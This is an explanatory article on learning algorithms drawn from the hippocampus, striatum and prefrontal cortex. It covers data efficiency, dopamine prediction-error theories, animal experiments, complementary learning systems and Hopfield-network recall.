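# Learning algorithms drawn from the hippocampus, striatum and prefrontal cortex, and whether they learn from less data

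## What data-efficient learning means and what the three brain regions do

Data-efficient learning is learning that reaches a given level of skill from few examples or interactions. People and other animals are often good at it. As Lake and colleagues (2016) point out in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, a person who has seen one example of an unfamiliar handwritten character can usually recognise other people's versions of it. By contrast, MNIST, the usual collection of handwritten digits for testing image-recognition programs, supplies 6,000 training images of each digit. Researchers have looked for the source of this advantage in the brain, especially in three regions: the hippocampus, which helps to record single experiences; the striatum, which takes part in learning from reward; and the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and flexible behaviour. They have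 derived learning algorithms from theories about these regions and built some of them into machines. Whether such machines need less data than ordinary neural networks depends partly on what is included as data and the point from which it is counted.

### Data efficiency

*Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* (Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues, 2019) defines sample efficiency, another name for data efficiency, as the amount of data a learning system needs to reach a chosen level of performance. Another measure is how well different systems perform with the same amount of data. Both measures count data in examples, words or game moves, and exclude computing time, memory and electricity.

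In technical reports, "efficient" often means using less of something other than data. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) describes its two DeepSeek-V4 language models as highly efficient. On a text of a million tokens (words or pieces of words), the larger model needs 27% of the computation per token that an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, needed. But DeepSeek trained the larger model on 33 trillion tokens, so the saving is in computation, not training data.

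Extra computation can make up for a shortage of data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on computation. Going over the same text many times, or enlarging the network, at first improved its predictions of new text and then made them worse, because the network began to fit the peculiarities of its training text. They countered this with a much stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps the numbers inside a network small, and by averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks. Extrapolating to unlimited computation, they estimated that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much data to do equally well. Nothing in their method comes from a brain circuit, so if a brain-inspired system uses extra computation to save data, it has to beat an ordinary network with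 the same extra computation before the saving can be attributed to its brain-inspired design.

The exchange has limits. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis trained networks of 14 million to 600 million parameters on a fixed body of text, which they stretched by repeating or paraphrasing it. The benefit levelled off as they stretched the text further.

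People also confuse the amount of data needed to train a system from nothing with the amount an already trained system needs to adapt to a new task. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where the two amounts differ greatly. A program has to find a goal hidden somewhere on a circle around its starting position. If it has already trained on many such problems, with the goal in different places, it finds a new goal within a handful of attempts, while a standard algorithm that starts from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of interactions. However, the earlier training requires considerably more data than ordinary training, and it may leave the program worse at other kinds of tasks. A claim that a machine "learns from five examples" therefore means little unless we know what the machine learned from before. The same is true of the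 person with the unfamiliar character, who has had years of practice at seeing and reading.

### Standard deep learning

A neural network is a large set of simple calculations linked by weights, numbers that set how strongly one unit influences the next. Training consists of adjusting the weights. The network processes an example, and a formula called the loss measures how far its output is from the desired one. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This quantity is the gradient, and gradient descent uses it to move each weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

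new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is small. Kim and colleagues got the best results from their regularised networks with rates of 0.001 and 0.003. Small steps are necessary because the network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so a large correction for one example can erase what it learned from earlier ones (catastrophic interference). As a result, a single experience barely changes the network, however informative it is.

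Botvinick and colleagues add that such networks also learn slowly because they have weak inductive bias. Inductive bias is the set of assumptions a learner starts with about which patterns are likely. A learner that considers only ten possible rules can find the right one after a few examples, provided it is among the ten. A generic neural network can fit an enormous range of patterns, so it needs many examples to rule out the wrong ones. Some brain-inspired proposals get around the small steps with a fast memory for single events, while others supply the missing assumptions through long training on related tasks.

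Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, can also adapt without gradient descent. In in-context learning, a model adapts to examples or instructions in its input while its weights stay the same. The LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that a model given one example of a new notation will often use it correctly for the rest of the session. What the model learns this way exists only in its temporary activity and is lost once the example is no longer in the input. In-context learning also doesn't reduce the amount of data needed for the original training. According to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026), the ability typically appears only after far more training text than a child ever hears.

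"Standard deep learning" here means neural networks trained by gradient descent, with no parts taken from specific brain circuits except those already in common use. The exception is needed because common practice already includes many ideas from neuroscience.

### Reward, value and a corridor of three rooms

Much of the work on the striatum and the hippocampus uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the "agent") learns by acting and receiving rewards. The state is the situation the agent is in, an action is something it can do there, and the reward is a number it receives at each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The goal is to maximize total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. Each reward is multiplied by the discount, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The value of a state is the total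 future reward expected from it after discounting.

Suppose that three rooms, A, B and C, stand in a row. An agent starts in A and walks through B to C, where the walk ends. Rooms A and B give no reward, room C gives a reward of 1, and the discount is 0.9. A reward in the present room counts in full, which is also the convention of Beck and colleagues. The values are then:

- Room C: 1
- Room B: 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
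- Room A: 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81

These are the true values. An agent that enters the corridor for the first time must estimate them from its walks, and learning algorithms differ in how many walks they need. Good estimates guide choices long before any reward arrives. An agent in A can tell from B's value of 0.9 that going there is a good idea, even though B itself gives no reward. The choice of discount matters more over longer distances. In a corridor of fifty rooms, the first room would have a value of about 0.006 with a discount of 0.9, and about 0.61 with the discount of 0.99 that Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017) used in *Neural Episodic Control*.

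The corridor is a small example of sparse reward, feedback that arrives so rarely that most actions get no signal of success or failure. In the Atari video game Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping across drifting ice floes, and the game awards points for each useful jump. Lake and colleagues observe that without those points, a learning program would have to act at random until it happened to complete an igloo. Another Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, gives so little feedback that people far outplayed the programs of the time. Pritzel and colleagues point out that sparse rewards also make the network predict the rare large rewards badly, because nearly all of its examples have a reward of zero.

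A related difficulty is learning from unstructured data, meaning a raw stream of experience without labels, instructions or marked boundaries between tasks. In MNIST, by contrast, each image contains one digit and comes with a label that gives the right answer. An animal exploring a field gets no labels and no signal that foraging has ended and escaping has begun. It has to work out which parts of the stream belong together and which are worth keeping.

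### The three brain regions

In humans and other primates, the hippocampus lies in the medial temporal lobe, towards the middle of the brain; in rodents, it sits between the neocortex and the thalamus. *Implicating neuroinflammation in hippocampus, prefrontal cortex and amygdala with cognitive deficit* lists its main parts as the dentate gyrus, the cornu ammonis (fields CA1 to CA4) and the subiculum. Neuroscientists associate the hippocampus mainly with episodic memory, which stores single experiences, each recorded once and retrievable later. The review *Visual memory* traces much of this view to the patient H.M., who could no longer form such memories after a surgeon removed large parts of the region on both sides. The hippocampus is also involved in navigation. *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment* reports that rats and monkeys with hippocampal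 damage do poorly in mazes, and that homing pigeons with damage to the corresponding structure have trouble getting back to their loft.

The striatum lies beneath the cortex and is the main input structure of the basal ganglia, a group of nuclei that help to select actions. It consists of the caudate, the putamen and the nucleus accumbens. Most of the cortex sends signals to it, according to *The basal ganglia and the cerebellum in human emotion*, and two areas of the midbrain supply it with dopamine, a chemical messenger that responds to reward and motivation. According to *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, an unexpected reward raises the level of dopamine, which strengthens recently active connections onto certain striatal neurons. What the animal sensed and did just before the reward then has more influence on what it does next time.

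The prefrontal cortex is the front part of the frontal lobes, behind the forehead. Neuroscientists associate it with holding information in mind, following rules, planning, and adapting when circumstances change. *Looking beneath the surface*, a review of frontotemporal dementia, describes several parallel loops that run from the frontal cortex through the striatum and the thalamus and back. The idea of most interest for machine learning is a proposal by Wang and colleagues, summarised by Botvinick and colleagues, that dopamine slowly adjusts the connections of prefrontal circuits over many tasks. In this proposal, the activity of those circuits eventually becomes a learning procedure itself, fast enough to handle a new task without further changes to the connections.

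### Two comparisons that motivate the field

The first comparison comes from video games. In 2015 Mnih and colleagues introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learned to play 49 Atari games from the images on the screen. It estimated the value of every available action in each state and usually chose the action with the highest estimate. Pritzel and colleagues wrote that it needed more than 200 hours of play to match a person's score after two. That figure is rough, since Lake and colleagues, whom they cite for it, give about 924 hours of training per game, against roughly two hours of practice for the professional player used as the reference. Even after that much training, the DQN scored less than 10% of the professional's score on Frostbite, while two authors from Lake's paper matched the professional within 20 minutes of play, after watching a two-minute video. Later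 agents have passed the typical human score after about two hours of play.

The second concerns language. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, including speech they overhear, according to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. Frontier language models are trained on tens of trillions of tokens. DeepSeek-V4 was trained on 33 trillion, or about 330,000 tokens for every word a child hears by that age, though the ratio is somewhat lower if the tokens are converted to whole words.

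Researchers dispute whether either comparison is fair, since a child or a professional gamer has earlier experience that a new network lacks. Frank's work suggests that such experience matters a good deal. He analysed repeated vocabulary reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months and fitted a model with an exponent that equals 1 if a given amount of speech contributes equally to learning at every age. His estimates ran from 10.6 to 13.3, so older children learned far more from the same amount of speech. For networks that he trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, the exponent stayed close to 1. The result rests on parents' reports and on statistical fit, and it cannot separate the effect of a maturing brain from the help that known words give in learning new ones. Still, it suggests that the gap between children and networks widens as the child learns, rather than staying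 at a fixed ratio.

### How much of the brain is already in standard methods

In both comparisons, the machine learner already uses ideas from neuroscience. The DQN used replay, the reactivation of stored experiences so that a system can learn from them again. It kept past moments of play in a buffer and went back to each frame about eight more times on average. It also learned from a prediction error, the difference between the reward expected and what then happened, and neuroscientists have proposed that dopamine carries a similar signal. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) lists further borrowings, including the convolutional network, whose layered design comes from the visual system. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest in training language models on roughly as much language as a child encounters, cited memory replay in humans when they let entrants train on the same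 text repeatedly.

Whether a method is called "brain-inspired" or "standard" therefore depends as much on its age as on its design, which affects how to interpret experiments. The agent that Pritzel and colleagues built around a hippocampus-like memory also has a replay buffer, though a smaller one than the DQN's. If it learns faster than a DQN, replay itself can't explain the difference, so the cause must be the added memory or something else that differs between the two programs.

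## What experiments on animals and patients show

Pritzel and colleagues gave their program a separate memory for single events, an idea that came from studies of patients and laboratory animals who had lost such a memory. The idea of a prediction error came from brain recordings in animals that were learning to expect rewards. In both cases researchers watched an animal learn, recorded from a brain region or interfered with it, and inferred an algorithm from the results.

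### Learning from a single event

In 1953, William Scoville operated on H.M., a 27-year-old man, to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards H.M. could not form new episodic memories, but he could still hold a conversation and remember his childhood. The psychologist Brenda Milner found that he could also learn a skill. Over three days he got better at tracing the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, although he did not remember having done the task before. This suggested that the brain records events and builds skills by different means. It did not show exactly which tissue records events, because Scoville had removed the amygdala and some nearby cortex as well as part of the hippocampus.

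Researchers can interfere with the brain more precisely in animals. Steele and Morris (1999) trained rats to find a platform hidden just below the surface of a pool, and moved the platform every day. A normal rat had to search on its first swim of the day but took a much shorter route on its second, having learned the new location from one success. Steele and Morris gave some rats AP5, a drug that blocks a receptor that neurons need to strengthen many of their connections. The drugged rats did as well as the others when the two swims were 15 seconds apart, but much worse when they were 20 minutes or two hours apart. They could still swim, see and remember the location for 15 seconds, so the drug had apparently prevented them from forming a lasting memory of it. However, all the rats had practised the routine beforehand, so the only thing they learned from a single trial was the platform's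 location that day.

Bittner and colleagues (2017) found a mechanism by which one event can leave such a trace. They studied place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when the animal is at a particular spot (the cell's place field), by recording from inside single neurons while mice ran on a treadmill. Occasionally a neuron produced a plateau potential, an unusually long and strong electrical discharge, and on later laps it fired around the spot where the discharge had occurred. The researchers could also create a place field by injecting current into a neuron when the mouse reached a chosen spot. This took a few laps, and sometimes only one. The discharge strengthened inputs that were active several seconds before or after it, whereas older accounts require two neurons to fire within a fraction of a second of each other, many times over. Bittner and colleagues named the process behavioural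 time-scale plasticity because animals' behaviour unfolds over seconds. Gradient descent takes small steps and so avoids single changes of this size.

The hippocampus also seems to contribute to learning when there is no task. *Where learning paths meet* (Ferrari, de Lange and Akrami, 2026) describes an experiment in which disrupting the upper part of the hippocampus impaired mice's learning of patterns in a stream of sounds. The mice were not rewarded for learning the patterns, and they could still tell the sounds apart. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to learning from unstructured data.

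### Replay

An animal may go over a single experience many times. Wilson and McNaughton (1994) recorded from dozens of place cells at once while rats slept, explored, and slept again. Cells that fired together during exploration tended to fire together more in the sleep afterward than in the sleep before. The study compared pairs of cells, so it could not show that the rats' brains repeated a whole route in order. Lee and Wilson (2002) found such ordered sequences, which ran about twenty times faster than the original experience.

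None of these recordings showed that replay helps an animal learn. Jadhav and colleagues (2012) tested this by interfering with sharp-wave ripples, the short bursts of fast rhythmic activity that accompany much replay. Their rats ran on a W-shaped track and earned food by visiting the two outer arms in turn, returning to the centre arm each time. While the rats were awake, a computer detected each ripple as it began and triggered an electrical pulse that cut it short. Control rats received their pulses a fraction of a second later, so most of the ripple survived.

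The rats with disrupted ripples were worse than the controls at learning which outer arm to visit next, a choice that depends on remembering the last one, but they learned to return to the centre just as well. So ripples contribute to some kinds of learning and not to others, even within one task. The pulse silenced everything that happens during a ripple, though, so we can't tell whether losing the replayed route caused the deficit. The assumption behind the DQN's replay buffer is that replaying experience helps learning.

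### Earlier knowledge

Tse and colleagues (2007) showed that fast learning can depend on what an animal already knows. They trained rats in an arena with several sand-filled wells. Each rat tasted a flavour in its start box, which indicated which well held more of the same food. The rats needed several weeks to learn six pairs of flavours and places. They then learned two new pairs in one trial each and still remembered them a day later. Rats did not learn this quickly in an unfamiliar arena where they had no established pairs.

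The researchers also removed the hippocampus in some rats after the single trial. The new memories were lost if the surgery took place three hours later but survived if it took place two days later, so by then the rats no longer needed the hippocampus for them. Many neuroscientists had expected that to take weeks or longer.

Saxena and McNaughton (2024), in *Bridging Neuroscience and AI*, call a body of organised knowledge a schema. In their view, the neocortex, which usually learns slowly, can learn almost as fast as the hippocampus when new information fits an existing schema. They connect this with the psychologist Donald Hebb's much older observation that rats raised in his home solved problems better than rats raised in the laboratory.

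Tse's rats, like the goal-finding program that Beck and colleagues describe, learned quickly only after long practice on similar problems. The experiment supports the view that a learner with the right prior knowledge needs few examples, but it is not evidence that a hippocampus alone would have learned as quickly without that knowledge.

### Two solutions to one maze

Packard and McGaugh (1996) compared the hippocampus and the striatum in rats. In training, the rats always entered a plus-shaped maze from the same arm, say the south, and found food in the same side arm, say the west. A rat could reach the food by going to its location or by turning left. To find out which the rat had learned, the researchers occasionally started it from the north. A rat that had learned the location still went west, while a rat that had learned to turn left went east.

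In a test after a week of training, most rats went to the place. A week later, most repeated the turn. Before each test the researchers injected some rats with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, to silence either the hippocampus or the caudate, a part of the striatum, for a short time:

| Region silenced | After about one week | After about two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Mostly went to the place | Mostly repeated the turn |
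| Hippocampus | No clear preference | Mostly repeated the turn |
| Caudate | Mostly went to the place | Mostly went to the place |

When the caudate was silenced in the second test, the rats went back to the earlier solution, so they had kept the memory of the place after it stopped guiding their choices. They showed no preference in the first test with the hippocampus silenced, which suggests that the striatum had not yet learned a usable habit. Both regions were learning from the same trials, but the hippocampus reached a workable answer sooner. This is some of the best evidence that a brain learns faster by running two learning systems side by side, although it comes from one simple choice.

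### What dopamine signals

Work on the striatum has centred on dopamine. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) drew on recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys learning to expect fruit juice after a signal. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training they fired at the signal and no longer responded to the juice, and if the juice did not come, their firing dropped when it was due. They proposed that dopamine carries the prediction error of temporal difference learning, an algorithm that corrects each estimate of value by comparing it with the next one. In the corridor of three rooms, the response would begin in room C and move back towards A.

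Behaviour also fits the proposal. Once an animal has learned that a sound predicts food, it usually fails to learn about a light that later accompanies the sound, as Ferrari and colleagues recount. The food no longer surprises the animal, so there is no prediction error to learn from.

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed that animals work backwards instead. When a reward arrives, the animal looks back in memory and checks whether some cue came before it more often than chance would explain. It then converts the answer into a prediction with Bayes' rule:

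P(reward given cue) = P(cue given reward) × rate of rewards ÷ rate of cues

Suppose a mouse hears 20 tones in an hour and gets 10 rewards, 8 of them after a tone. Looking back from the rewards, a tone preceded 0.8 of them. Multiplying this by the ratio of rewards to tones, 10/20, gives 0.4, which is the fraction of tones that were followed by a reward. Because rewards are rarer than cues, an animal that looks back from each reward doesn't have to maintain a prediction for every sight and sound. In this theory, known as ANCCR, dopamine marks an event as one whose causes are worth learning.

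The two theories make similar predictions for most classic experiments, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests in which they differ. In one, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random moments, every 12 seconds on average. If dopamine signals surprise, the first drops should have produced the largest response, but the response grew with experience in every mouse, even though the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop. In another test, two cues in a row led to a reward, and the researchers suppressed the dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. Their temporal difference model predicted that the mice would learn nothing, but all of them learned. The team also saw no sign of the dopamine response shifting gradually from the reward back to the cue, though Amo and colleagues had reported such a shift the same year.

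Temporal difference learning makes no prediction until someone specifies its states, that is, how the animal divides up its experience, and this is the weak point of these tests. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out every possible division. They regard the freedom to choose the states as a fault in the theory, because with enough of it the theory could fit any result.

### The defence of the prediction error

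Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, replied with their own experiment. Mice learned that an odour led to water 75% of the time. The researchers then gave two groups the same amount of extra water between those trials. One group got it without warning, while the other got it after a new odour that signalled it. In both groups the first odour still led to water 75% of the time, and it preceded the same share of all rewards. A learner that looks back from rewards should therefore treat the two cases alike. But the mice licked less in response to the first odour only when the extra water came without warning, and their dopamine response to that odour also fell much further in that group.

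Temporal difference learning can explain the difference through the value of waiting. The dopamine response to a cue reflects how much the cue raises the value of expected future reward. Unannounced water makes the waiting period more valuable, so the odour adds less. If a second odour always comes before this water, the water is slightly further off and waiting is less valuable.

This explanation works only if the model uses suitable states. The simplest version, which ignores the waiting period, predicted no change in either group. The best-fitting version divided the wait into an early and a late part, but the researchers had designed it by hand. To address the objection that this design was arbitrary, they trained small recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one moment to the next, on the sequence of odours and water alone. Using only the temporal difference error, the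 networks reproduced the results and developed similar states without being given them.

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* suggests in reply that mice may treat the two odours as partly interchangeable. Some odour would then still precede every reward in the announced condition, and this general association would protect the original one. The explanation is plausible, but it adds an assumption, much like the choice of states that its proponents object to.

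Other results support each side of the dispute, which remains unresolved. Garr, Cheng and Jeong (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, found that a causal-learning model fitted dopamine responses in rats better than a standard reinforcement learning model. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, replaced natural rewards with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres and followed the effects through the surrounding circuit. They interpret the results as support for temporal difference learning.

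A third group of findings suggests that dopamine signals errors in predicting more than just reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports that dopamine recorded in rats tracked prediction errors as they learned which neutral cue follows which, with no reward involved. The stimulation experiments in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues, 2020) also support this, because the stimulated rats learned links between events without the cues becoming valuable in themselves. Even defenders of the original theory call it "probably too simple" in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* (Gershman, Assad and colleagues, 2024).

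### Fewer rewards, more learning from each

The strongest support for the retrospective theory comes from a result that bears directly on data efficiency. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirsty mice that a short tone meant sugar water. One group had a minute between trials and the other had ten minutes, both for about an hour a day. The first group needed 94 trials on average before they licked in anticipation, and the second needed 8.8. The total training time did not differ between the groups, so nine out of ten trials in the first group had, in effect, taught the mice nothing extra.

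The pattern held for gaps from 30 seconds to ten minutes, but not for a gap of one hour. The rule predicted that mice in the one-hour group would learn within 1.3 trials, but they took 3.6. They still needed fewer trials than any other group, but took far more time to learn.

Burke and colleagues tested several simpler explanations. Mice with one-minute gaps but only six trials a day still learned slowly, so neither the fresh start each day nor a reduced appetite for sugar explains the effect. Leaving such mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes did not help. Playing other tones during the ten-minute gaps did not impair learning. The effect depended on the time between rewards rather than between tones. When the researchers left out half the rewards and kept the tones a minute apart, mice that learned needed 45 rewards, about half the usual number. This last result is hard to reconcile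 with theories in which learning depends on how much information a cue gives about the timing of the reward, such as the one in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (Balsam, Simpson and colleagues, 2024). In their usual form, these theories predict no change in the number of rewards needed.

The rule follows from the retrospective theory, in which the animal updates its estimate of how often a cue preceded reward only when a reward arrives, but tracks the overall rates of cues and rewards all the time. Bayes' rule gives a sensible answer only if both estimates cover the same stretch of the past, so if rewards come a tenth as often, each one has to count ten times as much. Ordinary temporal difference learning doesn't include this scaling. When Burke and colleagues added it by hand, the model came close to fitting the behaviour, though it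 still needed more training time at wide spacings.

The mice may instead get extra practice by replaying each reward during the long gaps. Distractor tones did not impair learning, which is evidence against this because the tones should have displaced some of the replay. The researchers concede, however, that replay favouring rewarded events would work much like their own theory.

Mice whose trials were widely spaced needed a tenth as many trials as the other mice, but they learned no faster in hours. A comparison between an animal and a machine can therefore depend on whether data is counted in trials or hours, even before considering earlier experience. The finding also concerns a very simple association, and Burke and colleagues suspect that skills requiring fine distinctions or precise movements do need repetition.

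### A second teaching signal

Dopamine may also teach animals to repeat their past actions. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low. Mice without the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, learned more slowly and never became as accurate. The same was true of mice that had lost only the dopamine neurons supplying the tail.

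In intact mice, dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the animal moved towards the side opposite the recording, regardless of the size of the reward. The response shrank as the mice learned which movement to make after each sound, and grew again when Greenstreet and colleagues replaced a familiar sound with white noise. They conclude that the dopamine signals an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. When they stimulated dopamine release there during a choice, the mice became more likely to make the same choice on later trials. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in this region responds to threats. Greenstreet and colleagues also saw these responses, and suggest that separate groups of neurons may produce the two signals.

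In the team's simulations, a controller trained only by action prediction errors never learned the task, because it repeated its mistakes. A controller trained by reward did learn it, and combining the two sped up learning because repetition strengthened the correct choices once most choices were right. Similarly, silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum in mice had little effect early in training, and had a consistent effect only once a mouse chose correctly more than about 65% of the time. As in the plus-maze, one system learned the correct choice first and another gradually took over.

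### From a brain region to an algorithm

Interference experiments can show that an animal needs a region, or a signal within it, for a particular kind of learning. The drug in the water maze and the pulses on the W-shaped track are good evidence of this, because the same animals performed normally on a closely matched test. Finding out what the region computes is harder. After more than 25 years of recordings, researchers still disagree about whether dopamine neurons implement temporal difference learning, and each side can explain the other's best result by adding an assumption.

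Even a correct account of what a brain region computes would not show whether a machine should copy it. Temporal difference learning was useful in computing before anyone linked it to dopamine, and it would remain useful if Jeong and colleagues were right to dispute that link. A mechanism may also help an animal only because the animal has limits that a computer does not. The hippocampus has to form a memory quickly because the event will not recur, whereas a computer can store every frame exactly and replay it. The animals in these experiments also had evolved senses and weeks of training in the same arena, and no experiment on a single brain region separates that region's contribution from the effects of these advantages. To find out whether a borrowed mechanism lets a machine learn from less data, researchers have to compare the same machine with and without it, trained on the same experience.

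## The theory of a fast memory beside a slow learner

A neural network that changes its weights in small steps needs many examples, but larger steps overwrite what it has learned. The theory of complementary learning systems proposes that the brain avoids this problem by using two learning systems. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) argued that the hippocampus quickly records single experiences, while the neocortex, the large outer sheet of the brain, slowly extracts what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus later reactivates its records, and each reactivation changes the neocortex a little.

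The theory grew out of the observation that people with hippocampal damage lose recent memories but keep old ones. In severe cases the loss reaches back 15 years or more. When experimenters damaged the same region in rats and monkeys at different times after learning, the animals remembered better if the surgery came later. A memory that only fades should get worse with age, so McClelland and colleagues concluded that the brain gradually builds a second version outside the hippocampus. They used a known fault of neural networks to explain why this takes so long.

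### Catastrophic interference with two weights

A network with two inputs and one output is enough to show the fault. Its answer is

answer = w₁ × first input + w₂ × second input

and both weights start at 0. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's own input, so a weight whose input is 0 stays put.

Suppose the network first learns that the input (1, 1) should give 1. Both weights rise together and stop at (0.5, 0.5). It then trains only on a second example, in which (1, 0) should give 0. Only the first weight can move, and it falls to 0. The second answer is now right, but the first has dropped to half its correct value. The two examples never contradicted each other, since the weights (0, 1) satisfy both. The network finds those weights if it keeps going back to the first example:

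| Training so far | Weights | Answer to (1, 1), should be 1 | Answer to (1, 0), should be 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Then the second alone | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Back to the first | (0.25, 0.75) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Back to the second | (0, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0 |
| Many more rounds | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Each round halves the remaining error, so ten rounds bring it below 0.001. But this requires training the network on the first example ten times, and outside a laboratory an event may never recur.

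The damage can be worse in larger networks. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a network on a list of word pairs such as "locomotive–dishtowel", then on a second list that paired "locomotive" with "banana". The network lost nearly all of the first list before it got any of the second list right. People given the same test still recall more than half of the first list after mastering the second.

McClelland and colleagues ran a similar simulation with a network that had learned an organised body of facts about plants and animals. They then taught it that a penguin is a bird that swims and cannot fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but began to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. When they mixed the penguin in with the old facts, it learned more slowly, with little damage to its other knowledge.

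### Why the slow learner is slow

Small steps also reduce the random error in a learner's estimates, though they slow learning. Suppose a learner estimates what share of dogs are friendly, and the true share is 90%. After each dog, it moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 (friendly) or 0 (unfriendly). With a fraction of 0.5, it learns fast, but its estimate never settles and is typically off by about 17 percentage points. With a fraction of 0.01, the typical error eventually shrinks to about 2 points, but after 100 dogs the estimate has moved, on average, only 63% of the way from the first guess to the true share.

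McClelland and colleagues argue that this trade-off applies to any learner that adjusts a summary after each example and then discards the example. A learner can avoid the trade-off by keeping its examples, which is the role of the second memory.

The theory has changed since 1995, partly because the rats learned new pairs of flavours and places in one trial once they knew the arena. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) describes simulations that taught the plant-and-animal network about one new animal. When the animal was a bird that could fly, like the birds the network already knew, the network learned quickly and forgot nothing. When it was a bird that swam instead, the network learned slowly and needed the old examples mixed in, even though the learning-rate setting was the same. A mathematical analysis of multilayer networks by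 Saxe and colleagues explains the difference by showing that how fast such a network learns depends on what it already knows and how well the new information fits. Kumaran and colleagues therefore dropped the claim that the neocortex is always slow. In the revised theory, a fast store saves the most data on arbitrary facts and exceptions, because existing knowledge does not help the neocortex learn them.

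### Keeping memories apart

A network can avoid interference by giving each experience its own neurons. In the two-weight example, one unit could respond only to the combination (1, 1) and another only to (1, 0). Each example then has its own weight, so the network can learn it in a single large step without disturbing the other. But neither unit responds to a new input such as (0, 1), so this network cannot produce an answer for it. The slow network, which has arrived at the weights (0, 1), outputs 1. This generalisation is correct if the second input really does determine the answer.

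In this theory, the dentate gyrus recodes similar inputs as more distinct patterns, a process called pattern separation. Kumaran and colleagues report that in rodents about 200,000 neurons in the entorhinal cortex, the gateway to the hippocampus, feed about a million cells in the dentate gyrus. Only about 0.5 to 1% of those cells are active at once, because each needs several active inputs before it fires. With so few cells active, patterns are unlikely to overlap much. Two random patterns that each use 1% of the cells share, on average, 1% of their active cells, compared with 50% if each pattern used half the cells.

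The reverse operation, pattern completion, recovers a whole memory from a fragment, and in the theory it takes place in field CA3. Connections among the CA3 neurons active during an event grow stronger, so if some of these neurons fire again, they reactivate the others. Someone who once met a lion at a watering hole will think of the lion on seeing the watering hole again, and can keep away after a single encounter.

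### Recall in a Hopfield network

The standard mathematical model of pattern completion is the Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield introduced in 1982. Each unit is either +1 or −1. To store a pattern, the network adds the product of every two units' values to the weight between them, which takes one exposure and no gradient descent. For recall, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and takes the sign of the total:

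new state = sign(W × old state)

where W is the table of weights. Suppose the network has stored (1, 1, −1, −1) and receives the damaged cue (1, 1, −1, 1). Multiplying the cue by the weights gives (2, 2, −2, −2), and the signs of these numbers restore the pattern.

With many patterns the stored products begin to blur together. A classical network of 1,000 units can hold about 138 random patterns if it may make small errors. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, analysed a modern version whose units take any value. Its update rule is

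new state = X softmax(β Xᵀ × old state)

The columns of X are the stored patterns. The network compares its state with every stored pattern and uses softmax to convert the similarities into weights that add up to 1. The new state is the weighted average of the patterns. β sets how strongly the weights favor the best match.

For example, suppose a memory stores two patterns, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and receives the cue (0, 1), in which the first entry is missing. The cue's similarities to the two patterns are 1 and −1. With β = 1, the patterns' shares are 0.88 and 0.12, and recall gives (1, 0.76). With β = 4, recall gives (1, 0.999), which is almost exactly the first pattern.

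Ramsauer and colleagues proved that if a pattern is well separated from the others, one update of this network retrieves it with an error that shrinks exponentially as the separation grows. They also proved that the number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with the number of units. The advantage over a classical network appears only in large networks. With one of the paper's example settings, the theorem guarantees about 11 patterns for 75 units, roughly as many as a classical network can store. For 1,000 units, the same formula gives more than 10³⁰. These figures are for how many patterns the network can tell apart, but it still has to keep every pattern in X, so the storage it needs grows with each memory.

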